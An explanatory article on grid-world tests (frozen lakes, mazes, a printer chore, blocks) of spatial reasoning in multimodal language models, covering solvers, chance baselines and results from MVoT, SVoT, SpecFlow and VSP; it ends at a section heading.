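# Grid-world tests of spatial reasoning in multimodal language models

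## What a grid world is and why researchers use it

A grid world is a board of cells with fixed rules, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Examples include mazes, frozen lakes with holes in the ice, warehouse puzzles with boxes to push, and floor plans of simplified rooms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compares the board to a chess board. The agent always occupies one cell, and it can only interact with what is in that cell or move to one of the four cells beside it.

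Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, have long tested their methods on such boards. Since about 2024, the boards have also become a common test for multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. The tester shows the model a picture of a board and asks what is in a cell, where a move leads, or how to reach the goal. Many models failed at this even on small boards that a child could handle. A wrong route can come from misreading the picture as easily as from bad planning, so much of the research goes into telling the two apart.

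A researcher defines a grid world by its states, moves, rules, goal and hazards. The state is everything on the board that can change. In a maze that is only the player's position, so a maze with 14 open cells has 14 states. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked cells but cannot pull them, the state also includes the boxes' positions, and a single box on an empty 4×4 board already gives 16 × 15 = 240 states. The moves are usually up, down, left and right. The rules give the next state for every state and move. For example, with rows counted from the top and columns from the left, "down" takes the player from (r, c) to (r + 1, c), but the player stays put if a wall or the edge of the board is in the way. The goal is a state to reach, such as the player standing on the treasure. Hazards are cells that end the attempt in failure, such as holes or lava, whereas bumping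 into a wall only wastes a move.

Researchers in reinforcement learning add a reward to each step and call the result a Markov decision process, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen move. Leike and colleagues, for instance, give +50 for entering the goal cell and −1 for every step, so shorter routes score higher. *GriddlyJS* (2022), a paper on a browser tool for building grid worlds, includes Go and chess in the definition, but cautions that grid worlds do not suit every kind of reinforcement learning research.

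### A four-by-four board

Take a frozen lake with four rows and four columns. The player starts in the top left corner (row 1, column 1) and has to reach the bottom right corner (row 4, column 4). Two cells are holes: the cell just to the right of the start, in row 1, column 2, and the bottom left corner, in row 4, column 1. In letters, with S for the start, F for frozen ice, H for a hole and G for the goal:

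```
S H F F
F F F F
F F F F
H F F G
```

The goal is three rows down and three columns to the right, so the shortest routes take six moves, three down and three right. There are 20 ways to order those moves. Ten begin with a move right, which drops the player into a hole. Of the ten that begin with a move down, one makes all three down moves first and ends in the corner hole, leaving nine safe routes.

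A program can find them by breadth-first search. It writes 0 in the player's cell and 1 in every safe cell one move away. Then it writes 2 in every safe cell that borders a 1 and has no number yet, and carries on outward until the goal has a number:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | hole | 4 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
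| Row 4 | hole | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The number in the goal cell is the length of the shortest route. Walking back from the goal through 5, 4, 3 and so on gives one such route, and following every possible way back finds all nine. If the numbering stops before it reaches the goal, no route exists. The program numbers each cell only once, so it numbers 14 cells here and at most 400 on a 20×20 board, even though an empty 20×20 board has about 35 billion shortest routes between opposite corners. Researchers call a program that computes the correct answer this way a solver.

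Suppose a model misses the hole at row 1, column 2 when it reads the picture. 19 of the 20 orders then look safe to it, but ten of those 19 go into the hole, so even with faultless planning its plan will fail more often than not. The opposite mistake, seeing a hole where there is ice, usually does no harm on this board because there is another way round. The exceptions are the cells that every route needs. An imagined hole at row 2, column 1 cuts the player off from the goal, so even a careful planner would wrongly report that the goal can't be reached.

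Misplacing the player is worse. A model that puts the player one row too low, at row 2, column 1, will find nine five-move routes that seem safe, but all nine fail. Six enter the hole on the first move, and the other three end one row above the goal. Similar errors occur in practice. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, trained a model to reason in text about pictures of frozen lakes and traced 90.8% of its mistakes to wrong coordinates for the holes.

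### Where the stock boards came from

The frozen lake is a standard exercise from OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presents the toolkit as a collection of tasks with a common interface, meant to let researchers compare learning algorithms fairly. Gym lists FrozenLake under "toy text", a group of small tasks from the older literature. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the updated and maintained version of the library, and its documentation page *Toy Text* describes these tasks as easy to learn and therefore useful for debugging code.

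In that original form, the agent observes only the number of the cell it is standing on, from 0 to 15 on the 4×4 board, and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. It learns where the holes are by falling into them over many attempts. In a test for a language model, the model instead gets the whole map at the start and has to plan from it.

A second difference is that the ice in Gym's FrozenLake is slippery by default, which is easy to miss because both versions have the same name. According to Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, the player moves in the chosen direction only one time in three and otherwise slides to one side or the other with equal odds. The older documentation, Gym's *Frozen Lake*, gives the same default.

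On the board above, slipping changes the best first move from "down" to "left". All nine safe routes begin with "down", but a player who chooses it slides right, into the hole, one time in three. A player who chooses "left" can only bump into the edge or slide down to row 2, neither of which leads into the hole. A fixed list of six moves has only a 1 in 729 chance of going as intended throughout, so the agent needs a rule for every cell it might reach. Even perfect play sometimes fails. In a code change on GitHub, *FrozenLake*, a contributor calculated the best possible average reward and found that the library's own pass mark of 0.78 was out of reach. The project's wiki page, Gym's *FrozenLake v0*, had listed a pass mark of 0.9.

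Tests of planning in language models drop the slipping, so each move goes in the direction the model chose. A list of moves is then either right or wrong, and replaying it once is enough to check. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, extract the moves from the model's answer, run them on the board, and accept any sequence that avoids the holes and ends on the treasure. They also place the player and the treasure at random, whereas Gym always puts the player in the top left corner and the treasure in the bottom right. Scores on the slippery and non-slippery versions measure different things, so they are not comparable.

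Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) built the maze-dataset library, described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, to study out-of-distribution generalization, which is how a model performs on test cases unlike those in its training. They also wanted a task simple enough that researchers could look inside a trained network and work out how it solves the task. The user picks an algorithm for generating mazes, and the library stores that choice with the mazes so that later readers know exactly how the training and test sets differ. The mazes have no holes. A wall is a missing connection between two neighbouring cells, and the only difficulty is finding the way through.

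BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household chores in a realistic physics simulator, takes a great deal of computing to run, so *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt 20 of the chores on a grid that runs at about 600 frames a second on an ordinary laptop. The agent has 15 actions. Three move it (forward, turn left, turn right), so unlike the player on the lake, it faces a particular way. The others act on objects: pick up, drop, open, slice and so on. The grid is three layers high, so a plate can stand on a table. The easiest chore is installing a printer, which means moving it from the floor to a table and switching it on. Washing pots and pans takes hundreds of actions and involves more than ten objects.

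Nobody designed these three for multimodal language models, but they were available, and Li and colleagues used all three in their picture tests in 2025.

### Why researchers test on grids

The most practical reason to use grid worlds is that the answers are exact. A solver gives the right answer to every question about a board, including questions about intermediate steps, such as where the player is after the seventh move. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, ran their solver's answers through their scoring program to confirm that they scored 100%, so that any lost point had to be the model's error.

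Grading is exact only if the grader accepts every correct answer. On the 4×4 board, a grader with a single stored route would mark eight of the nine correct answers wrong. Replaying the moves avoids this problem. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) instead generates mazes without loops, so each has exactly one route. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) lists up to 50 accepted shortest routes for each maze. An empty 5×5 board has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, so this cap could in principle reject a correct answer on a very open board.

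Grids also offer some protection against memorised answers. FrozenLake's stock 4×4 map was probably in a language model's training data, because the public documentation prints it in full. A randomly generated board is less likely to have appeared there. Counting every placement of a player, a goal and any number of holes, including unsolvable boards, there are about 3.9 million 4×4 boards and roughly 2 × 10²² 8×8 boards. The protection is weak for 3×3 boards, because there are only 9,216 of them and a large training set could cover most of them.

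A grid world can also be written as text. The four lines of letters above carry the same information as the picture of the lake, and so does a list of coordinates for the player, the goal and the holes. A researcher can therefore give a model the same board once as an image and once as text, which is called paired input. Zhang and colleagues define the visual cost as the accuracy with text minus the accuracy with images, meaning the accuracy lost when a model has to read the board from pixels. Models can misread text too. In an episode shown in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent on a text grid passed below a strip of lava, miscounted its column, and lost the game on its next move up.

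Finally, researchers can vary one source of difficulty at a time. Rodríguez Salgado's mazes run from 5×5 to 20×20, with walls on 0–55% of the cells available for them and up to 25 traps, which block the way like walls but look different. In one group, all the mazes are 9×9 and only the wall density changes. Another group has six pairs of mazes, each generated from the same random seed, with traps in only one maze of the pair. The renderer, the program that turns a maze into an image, can also draw the same maze as forest, desert, dungeon or meadow, so any change in a model's score comes from the drawing.

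Path length has to be set separately from board size because a large board can have the start right beside the goal. In the loop-free maze set, every board is 10×10, and the difficulty levels differ only in the length of the route: 1 to 6 moves, 7 to 17, or 18 to 30. Neuhaus and colleagues also count turns. For each board, they record the fewest turns and the fewest different directions that any shortest route needs. The 4×4 lake needs two turns and two directions. Their hardest boards need up to eight turns or all four directions, and using all four means the player has to move away from the goal to reach it.

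### Size makes reading harder as well as planning

A larger board makes planning harder. The trip between opposite corners is 6 moves on a 4×4 board and 38 on a 20×20 one, and the model has to keep track of its position the whole way. But a larger board also has more cells to read, and the number of cells grows much faster than the length of the route.

Suppose a model reads each cell correctly with probability p, and errors in different cells are independent. It then reads a whole board of n rows and n columns correctly with probability p raised to the power n². The table uses p = 0.99, and for comparison gives the same 99% reliability to each step of tracking the player:

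| Board | Cells | Whole board read correctly | Moves, corner to corner | Every move tracked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 16 | 85% | 6 | 94% |
| 8×8 | 64 | 53% | 14 | 87% |
| 20×20 | 400 | 2% | 38 | 68% |

The model would have to cut its error rate from one cell in 100 to about one in 2,500 to read the whole 20×20 board correctly as often as the 4×4 one. So a falling score on larger boards does not show that a model plans badly.

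The arithmetic is only a guide, and it errs in both directions. It overestimates performance by holding p constant. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the row and column of a marked cell in a picture, a task called localization. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, got 40.4% right on 6×6 boards and 8.8% on 12×12 boards.

Compounding per-cell accuracy over a whole board is too pessimistic because it treats errors as independent and every cell as vital. In the same study, 75% of the localization errors of a larger open model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, were one cell off. That looks like miscounting, and a model that miscounts a column is likely to shift several cells together. A misread cell far from the route also often does no harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the strongest models in the study, located 97.0% of the marked cells. Compounded over a 6×6 board, that accuracy would give a perfect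 reading only about a third of the time, yet the model solved 82.2% of the Sokoban levels from pictures in a single answer. Locating one cell is not quite the same task as reading a board, but the gap is too large to fit the assumption that errors are independent and every cell matters.

A single error can make a model's whole answer wrong. Rodríguez Salgado found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misread an 8×8 maze as 10×10 and then gave routes for a maze of the wrong size.

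### Chance scores

A score means little without a baseline for guessing. On the 4×4 lake, a model that has located the player and the goal but noticed no holes would answer with three downs and three rights in random order, and would succeed 9 times in 20. The right baseline for boards like this one is therefore 45%, rather than the 0.2% (9 in 4,096) that six random moves would achieve.

The score a model can get by guessing varies by game. Zhang and colleagues played random moves on their boards and solved 0.5% of the Sokoban levels but about 7% of the mazes, so a model that scores 7% is above chance on Sokoban but not on the mazes. Chance scores are higher still on multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues ask which of four lettered cells a series of moves leads to, and random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

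A model can score above random guessing by following a simple shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues ask what a single move will do, there are five possible outcomes, so random guessing scores 20%. Three of the five are kinds of blocked move, and a model that never predicts a blocked move can still reach 40%. They therefore credit a model with applying the rules only if it scores above 40%. Similarly, 72 of the 100 mazes in Rodríguez Salgado's main set have a route to the goal, so a program that always answers "reachable" scores 72% on whether the goal can be reached. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off scored 71% in March 2026, and it called 25 of the 28 impossible mazes reachable.

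## Maze, printer and frozen lake: the Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought study

In January 2025, Li and colleagues tested a method they call Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT) on a maze, the printer chore and a frozen lake, three grid tasks of increasing complexity. In MVoT, a model states each move in words and then draws the resulting board.

In all three tasks, the model receives a picture of the starting board and the complete list of moves, and has to predict the outcome. Because it never chooses a move, the study tests state tracking (keeping the position and the board correct over many moves) much more than planning.

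The model predicts a different kind of outcome on each board. In the maze, it picks which of four lettered cells the moves lead to. On the printer board, it decides whether the chore succeeds, the pick-up fails, the drop fails, or an object is missing. On the lake, it decides whether the player reaches the gift, falls into a hole, or ends up safe somewhere else.

| | Maze | Printer | FrozenLake |
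|---|---|---|---|
| Board sizes | 3×3 to 6×6 | 7×7 to 10×10 | 3×3 to 6×6 |
| Objects that matter | 5 (start, four letters) | 3 (agent, printer, table) | 7.2 on average (player, gift, holes) |
| Types of action | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average number of actions | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Picture | plain lines and symbols | plain symbols | cartoon tiles |
| Training / test questions | 5,007 / 1,255 | 6,400 / 1,604 | 6,846 / 1,664 |
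| Score for always giving the commonest answer | 26% | 52% | 44% |

(Li and colleagues also give the printer boards as 5×5 to 8×8, which would fit if the larger figures include the wall around the room.)

The maze task is easier than it looks because a model can ignore the walls. Li and colleagues kept only sequences of moves that never hit a wall. In their printed example, the moves are down, left, left, up, up, which put the player two cells to the left of the start and one cell up. A model that can find the start and the four letters can get the answer by adding up the moves.

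In the frozen lake task, the order of the moves matters because a player who enters a hole stays there. In about half of the sequences that end in a hole, Li and colleagues added random moves after the fall, so a model can't just check what is in the final cell. The average number of objects also grows with the board, from 4.7 at 3×3 to 9.6 at 6×6.

### One printer item

Li and colleagues cut Mini-BEHAVIOR's 15 actions to seven: four moves, pick up, drop, and toggle, which switches the printer on. "Left" always means left in the picture, so the agent no longer has to turn. It can pick up the printer only from a neighbouring cell and put it down only when it is next to the table.

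In one of their examples the agent starts in column 2, row 7. The printer is on the floor in column 3, row 8, diagonally below the agent and so out of reach. The table fills columns 5 to 7 of rows 6 and 7. The nine actions go like this:

| Action | Agent's column, row | Carrying | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 2, 6 | nothing | |
| up | 2, 5 | nothing | |
| right | 3, 5 | nothing | |
| down | 3, 6 | nothing | |
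| down | 3, 7 | nothing | the printer is now directly below |
| pick up | 3, 7 | printer | the printer leaves the floor |
| right | 4, 7 | printer | the table is now directly to the right |
| drop | 4, 7 | nothing | the printer is on the table |
| toggle | 4, 7 | nothing | the printer is on |

The right answer is "success". The first five moves are a detour that takes the agent one cell to the right, which doesn't matter because the model only has to follow the route. Most of the difficulty is in checking whether the agent is next to the printer when it tries to pick it up and next to the table when it tries to put it down.

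Li and colleagues created failure cases by taking a board with a working sequence of actions, moving or removing the printer or the table, and replaying the same actions. If the printer above had been one column further right, the same nine actions would have ended in a pick-up error.

### Drawing the board after every move

Li and colleagues built MVoT on Anole-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters that can produce text and pictures in a single sequence. An image tokenizer makes this possible. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, each pointing to an entry in a fixed codebook of small visual patterns, and a matching decoder turns the list back into a picture. The model can then predict a picture one number at a time, just as it predicts text. It answers a question in these steps:

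1. It reads the starting picture, the rules and the full list of moves.
2. It writes down the first move.
3. It generates a picture of the board after that move.
4. It writes the next move, with all the earlier text and pictures in its context, and draws again.
5. When the moves run out, it gives the letter of its answer.

The maze pictures show the path as a growing trail of red arrows. The printer and lake pictures show only the current position, and the text for the printer board records whether the agent is carrying the printer.

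During training, the model draws each new board from a correct previous one, but during the test it works from its own drawings, so a mistake in one picture can spoil every picture after it. To prepare the model for this, Li and colleagues slightly degraded the training pictures by running them through the tokenizer and back a random number of times, from zero to ten.

### The token discrepancy loss

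Models that predict tokens are usually trained with a cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is crude for pictures, because one wrong codebook entry may look almost the same as the right one while another may put a hole where there should be ice, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

Li and colleagues added a second term, the token discrepancy loss, which penalises a wrong entry more the further it is from the right one. Each codebook entry has a vector that describes how it looks to the image tokenizer. Write d(k, j) for the mean squared difference between the vectors of entries k and j, t_i for the correct entry at position i of the picture, and P_i(j) for the probability that the model gives to entry j at that position. Then:

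```
L_D = sum over all positions i and all entries j of  P_i(j) × d(t_i, j)

L   = L_C + L_D
```

L_C is the cross-entropy loss over text and pictures, and L is the total loss that training minimises. L_D is the average distance between the entry the model would pick and the correct entry, summed over the whole picture.

Suppose the model gives the right entry a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong entry the other 0.4. If the wrong entry looks almost the same as the right one, at distance 0.1, this position adds 0.04 to L_D. If it looks quite different, at distance 2, the position adds 0.8. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.51 in both cases.

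The extra term is there because the image tokenizer is trained separately from the language model. Li and colleagues compared the ten image tokens most similar to a given one in each system and found that the two lists had only one token in common on average.

Without the extra loss, MVoT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 74.7% on mazes, from 95.1% to 72.3% on the printer task and from 85.6% to 72.6% on FrozenLake. On mazes, the share of drawings that showed the move correctly fell from 93.4% to 63.9%, and stray marks elsewhere in the picture became about five times as common. The same model trained to answer without intermediate steps scored 71.7% on mazes, 72.5% on the printer task and 77.9% on FrozenLake, so poor drawings gave almost no benefit on the first two tasks and lowered accuracy on FrozenLake.

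### Results

Li and colleagues compared MVoT with four other ways of training Anole-7B on the same questions. They also compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in 2024, which they did not tune.

| Accuracy (%) | Maze | Printer | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anole-7B, answer only | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Anole-7B, writes the agent's coordinates | 70.2 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| Anole-7B, writes coordinates of the agent and the objects | 97.9 | 98.1 | 61.5 |
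| Anole-7B, sees the boards in training but writes only text | 86.8 | 84.1 | 64.6 |
| Anole-7B, draws the boards (MVoT) | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 71.0 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 73.9 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o, shown MVoT's drawings | 85.6 | 64.4 | 80.2 |

Written reasoning with a full list of coordinates beat drawing on the maze and the printer task, where there are five objects or fewer to locate. On the lake it did much worse, and its accuracy depended heavily on the size of the board:

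| FrozenLake accuracy (%) | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning with coordinates | 94.0 | 72.3 | 50.0 | 39.1 |
| Drawing the boards | 86.2 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |

On the smallest lakes, written reasoning still did better. Across all sizes, misplaced holes account for roughly 580 of its 640 wrong answers. Li and colleagues found no errors of this kind on the other two tasks.

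The researchers' explanation is that drawing gets no harder as the board grows. The model changes the cells around the player and copies the rest of the picture, so it never has to write out the row and column of a hole. Reasoning in text requires the coordinates of every hole before the first move.

The results fit this. Listing the objects' coordinates as well as the agent's added 28 points on mazes and 38 on the printer task, but only 2 on the lake, where the list was often wrong. On the lake, the answer-only model also beat both versions that wrote out coordinates by at least 16 points. The model could evidently get a good deal of information about the holes from the picture, but lost some of it when it had to write their positions as coordinates.

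Li and colleagues couldn't check the lake drawings automatically because the tiles are too detailed, so they measured drawing accuracy only on the maze and the printer boards. It is therefore unclear how often the drawings were right on the lake, the one task where drawing clearly beat writing.

The two methods also fail on different questions. Written reasoning correctly answered nearly half of the lake questions that MVoT missed. Always choosing the method that was right would give a combined score of 92.5% on the lake, 99.8% on mazes and 100% on the printer task. These scores are a ceiling, since nobody knows how to tell in advance which method will be right.

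### Did GPT-4o reason better with pictures?

GPT-4o did badly on its own, and on the printer task it scored below the 52% that a program would get by always answering "success". When shown the boards that MVoT had drawn, it scored 12 points higher on mazes, 18 on the printer task and 34 on FrozenLake than it did with its own written reasoning. Li and colleagues present this as a sign that drawings can serve as a plug-in for other models.

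A simpler explanation is that the drawings contain the answer. The model that drew them had trained on thousands of questions of exactly this type. If it draws the last board correctly, GPT-4o only has to see whether the player is standing on the gift. The prompt encourages this by telling GPT-4o to simulate one action at a time, wait for "the environment" to return a picture, and not describe the picture in its reasoning.

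The scores also support this. The small model did better alone than when paired with GPT-4o on every task, by 7 points on mazes, 31 on the printer task and 5 on the lake. GPT-4o therefore added nothing useful to the small model's output, and lost much of the information in it on the printer task.

Li and colleagues do not report two controls that would help explain the gain. The first is to give GPT-4o correct boards straight from the simulator, which would show how much of the gain comes just from having the state. The second is to shuffle the drawings and see whether the score drops. Researchers later tried shuffling on Mirage, a model from *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) that answers the same three-way FrozenLake question.

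### Training and test boards from one generator

All of MVoT's test boards come from the same generator as its training boards, with the same sizes and drawing style. Li and colleagues removed duplicates, but for FrozenLake they describe removing only repeated move sequences on a given board. The same lake could therefore appear in both the training and test sets with different moves.

MVoT had trained on every board size from 3×3 to 6×6, so its flat results across those sizes don't show how it would do on unfamiliar ones. This training doesn't explain why drawing beat writing on the frozen lake, because the model that reasoned in writing trained on the same boards.

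Evidence on unfamiliar sizes comes from a related study led in part by the same first author. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned the three tasks into planning problems, in which the model gets only the starting picture and has to find a shortest route. The model is an image model that has never trained on text. It answers with a series of pictures, from which a program works out the moves. Xu and colleagues gave it a reward of +1 for a step towards the goal, 0 for a legal step that brought it no closer, and −5 for an illegal step. They tested it only on layouts that were not used in training.

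| Shortest route found (%), 2025 | FrozenLake | Maze | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not tuned | 72.0 | 21.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tuned to write the moves | 68.6 | 60.9 | 31.3 |
| Image-only model, tuned with rewards | 91.6 | 74.5 | 75.8 |
| The same image-only model, boards one size larger than in training | 20.4 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

The last row matters most. The image-only model found the shortest route on 82.4% of 6×6 lakes but only 20.4% of 7×7 lakes, which have one more row and column. These figures don't carry over directly to MVoT, which is a different model with an easier task, but both models learned to draw the same kinds of board from the same kinds of data.

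The order of difficulty also changes. In Li and colleagues' version, which supplies the moves, GPT-4o did best on the maze. In the planning version, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse on the maze than on the lake, probably because a model has to read the walls to plan its own moves.

Xu and colleagues found the same problem with written coordinates. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe the lake before planning, 25.7% of its coordinate lists and 22.3% of its letter grids didn't match the picture. Describing the board with coordinates still raised the score from 68.6% to 74.4%, so the effect of writing out the layout depends largely on how well the model reads the board. They also dispute that MVoT reasons in pictures, calling it "essentially a form of tool use" because the model makes its decisions in text and calls on itself for illustrations.

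### The same method on harder questions

Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SVoT*, retrained MVoT on new mazes and lakes and made the test harder. Their mazes include moves into walls, which leave the player in place, so the walls now affect the answer. They asked for the final position as an open-ended answer as well as a four-way choice. They also added a test set with longer move sequences and more objects than in training.

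MVoT's accuracy depended heavily on the question format. On 6×6 mazes, it picked the right option 83.3% of the time but stated the right final cell only 26.7% of the time. All the models in the comparison received the starting state in text, so misreading the first picture can't be the main cause of the gap. A model that has roughly followed the moves can often rule out three of the four options.

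Lei and colleagues' own method, SVoT, makes the model check each move in words ("no block above it"), write the new state as coordinates, and then draw the board. Reinforcement learning rewards each of these parts separately. The table gives the scores on 6×6 boards when the model has to state the result itself:

| Accuracy (%), 6×6 boards, 2026 | Maze, familiar | Maze, longer | FrozenLake, familiar | FrozenLake, longer |
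|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVoT | 26.7 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| SVoT without drawings | 70.0 | 25.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| SVoT | 81.7 | 36.7 | 83.3 | 55.0 |

("Longer" is the test set with longer move sequences and more objects.)

This is better evidence than the GPT-4o experiment that drawing helps, because it compares the same method with and without the drawings. The drawings add 10 to 20 points. But SVoT without drawings beats MVoT with them by 22 to 43 points, so most of the improvement comes from the explicit written check and the rewards.

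These MVoT scores are far below the original ones, partly because Lei and colleagues trained on only 500 examples per task and board size. They also left out the printer task, so their results don't show how MVoT would perform on longer tasks.

### SpecFlow and boards up to 20×20

MVoT keeps every board it draws in its context, at around a thousand tokens each, so a long route soon uses a lot of tokens. *Spectral-Progressive Thought Flow for Lightweight Multimodal Reasoning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SpecFlow, which keeps a single picture and overwrites it.

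SpecFlow pairs an 8-billion-parameter text model with a 20-billion-parameter image model. At each step the text model writes a short instruction, such as the next cell to aim for and the holes to avoid, and the image model changes the current picture to match. The image model works on the picture's cosine coefficients, the representation JPEG files use, in which low frequencies hold the broad layout and high frequencies the fine detail. It makes five small updates, adjusting the layout first and adding detail later.

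To keep the picture close to the instruction, the image model computes each update twice, once with the text and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

```
update = update without text + w × (update with text − update without text)
```

Shen and colleagues got the best results at w = 4. SpecFlow keeps only the latest picture in memory, so its context needs about half as much memory as MVoT's.

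They extended the three tasks to boards of 16×16 for mazes and lakes and 20×20 for the printer. The table gives success rates on the smallest and largest boards in their comparison, and the average over all twelve combinations of task and size:

| Success (%), June 2026 | Maze 4×4 | Maze 16×16 | Printer 8×8 | Printer 20×20 | Lake 4×4 | Lake 16×16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecFlow | 94.1 | 64.9 | 92.7 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 49.4 | 79.2 |
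| Gemini 3 Flash, not tuned | 94.4 | 61.3 | 92.7 | 70.2 | 86.6 | 46.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.1, not tuned | 91.8 | 58.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 83.3 | 42.9 | 74.5 |
| MVoT | 92.0 | 57.8 | 89.1 | 65.2 | 83.3 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, tuned to write the answer | 86.2 | 46.4 | 87.4 | 48.7 | 79.6 | 38.2 | 63.3 |

MVoT's accuracy on the lake does not stay steady as the grid grows. It scores 83.3% at 4×4, 78.9% at 8×8, 58.6% at 12×12 and 41.9% at 16×16. SpecFlow's accuracy falls more slowly, but it still fails on half of the largest lakes.

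Gemini 3 Flash, a general model with no training on these boards, came within 1.5 points of SpecFlow on average and matched it on the small boards. In January 2025 the best general model in the comparison had scored below 50% on two of the three tasks, so most of the advantage of specialised training disappeared in about a year and a half.

Fine detail mattered more on FrozenLake than on mazes. When Shen and colleagues restricted the image model to low frequencies, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.4% on mazes and from 87.9% to 82.4% on FrozenLake. This fits Li and colleagues' view that FrozenLake is hard partly because of its images.

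Comparing these scores with those from January 2025 is risky. Shen and colleagues say they follow MVoT's setup and describe the maze task as choosing among candidate cells, but the prompts they print ask for a complete plan of moves. If the prompts reflect the actual test, the scores measure planning. Shen and colleagues also list a single range of board sizes for the whole data set, so 16×16 boards probably appeared in training, and results on them would then be weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar sizes.

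### Tracking the board without drawing it

*Scaffolding Minds* (2026), a later study of the same tasks, trains a model to reason in internal vectors that stand in for the intermediate images. On FrozenLake, its lead over the best rival of the same type grew with the size of the board, reaching 19 points on the largest. The paper concludes that a model doesn't need to generate intermediate pictures, provided its internal representation captures the right structure. Drawing did help SVoT, so the two results together suggest that a model needs some reliable record of the board, and that a picture is one way to keep it.

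*Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) uses a similar approach on all three tasks. The model sees a single fixed picture of the starting board and updates a small memory after each action. The paper maps which parts of the picture influence each choice. On the lake, these are mostly the holes next to the player's current position, even though the picture still shows the player at the start. On the printer board, the influence shifts to the table once the agent has picked up the printer. These results come from selected examples, not a measurement over the whole test.

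*Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses the misread holes more directly. A teacher model receives the exact coordinates of the player, the goal and the holes, along with a correct plan, but no picture. A student model that sees only the picture then learns from the teacher.

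## VSP: separate tests of seeing and reasoning

*VSP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Visual Spatial Planning, a benchmark that tests seeing and reasoning separately to tell misreading from bad planning in general models. The first version had two scenarios, mazes and stacked blocks. In 2025, Wu and colleagues presented a larger version at ICCV, a computer vision conference, adding a collision problem, a street map and newer models. The larger version's scores are for models from early 2025 or before.

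### Four scenarios

The maze scenario is a frozen lake with holes and no walls. A program puts the player and the goal in random cells, makes each remaining cell a hole with 20% probability, and keeps only boards that have a safe route. The boards range from 3×3 to 8×8. The prompt shows what each tile looks like and explains the rules using the 4×4 lake worked through earlier as an example. The model has to list where the player, the goal and the holes are, plan one move at a time, check the plan, and finish by listing the moves as letters, such as L,L,R,U,D.

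A program can check answers in the blocks scenario as exactly as in a grid world, although the scenario is not strictly one. The model gets two photo-realistic pictures of coloured blocks stacked on a table, one showing the start and the other the goal. It may move only the top block of a stack, either onto another stack or onto the table. The difficulty is the smallest number of moves needed to reach the goal, which is 1, 3, 5 or 7.

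In the collision scenario, the picture shows a person, a car and a goal on a grid, and the text gives the speed and direction of the person and the car. The model works out when each will reach the goal, without planning a route, and reports a danger if the two times are within half a second. In the prompt's example, the car is 2 cells from the goal and moves at 1 cell per second, while the person is 1 cell away and moves at half a cell per second. Both arrive after 2 seconds, so the answer is yes.

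The fourth scenario uses a real map of New York, rotated so that the streets run north–south and east–west. A blue S and a red G mark two crossroads, and the model answers with the number of crossroads in each direction, such as "North: 1, East: 4".

These tasks are easy for people. Wu and colleagues gave 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 mazes to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who solved all of them.

### The sub-tasks

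Wu and colleagues wrote four sub-tasks for the mazes and four for the blocks. The collision and street-map scenarios have only a main task.

| Sub-task | Maze question | Blocks question | Random guess, maze / blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | Is there a hole in row 3, column 3? | What colour is the block at stack 2, level 3? | 50% / 17% |
| Relation | Where is the player relative to the goal? | Is the red block above the yellow one, below it, or in another stack? | 25% / 25% |
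| Whole scene | Which of four text maps matches the picture? | Which of four descriptions matches the picture? | 25% / 25% |
| Sequence | Is this list of moves safe? | Is this list of moves legal? | 50% / 50% |

The first three are meant to test perception and the last to test reasoning, though a model still has to read a picture to judge a list of moves. For the perception questions, difficulty depends on the size of the map (3×3 to 8×8) or the number of blocks (3 to 5). For the sequence questions, it depends on the number of moves, up to 9 on the maze and 7 on the blocks.

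The sub-tasks use different boards from the main task. For the single-cell question, Wu and colleagues generated new maps in which about half the cells are holes, so that a model can't score well by always answering "no".

### Scores in early 2025

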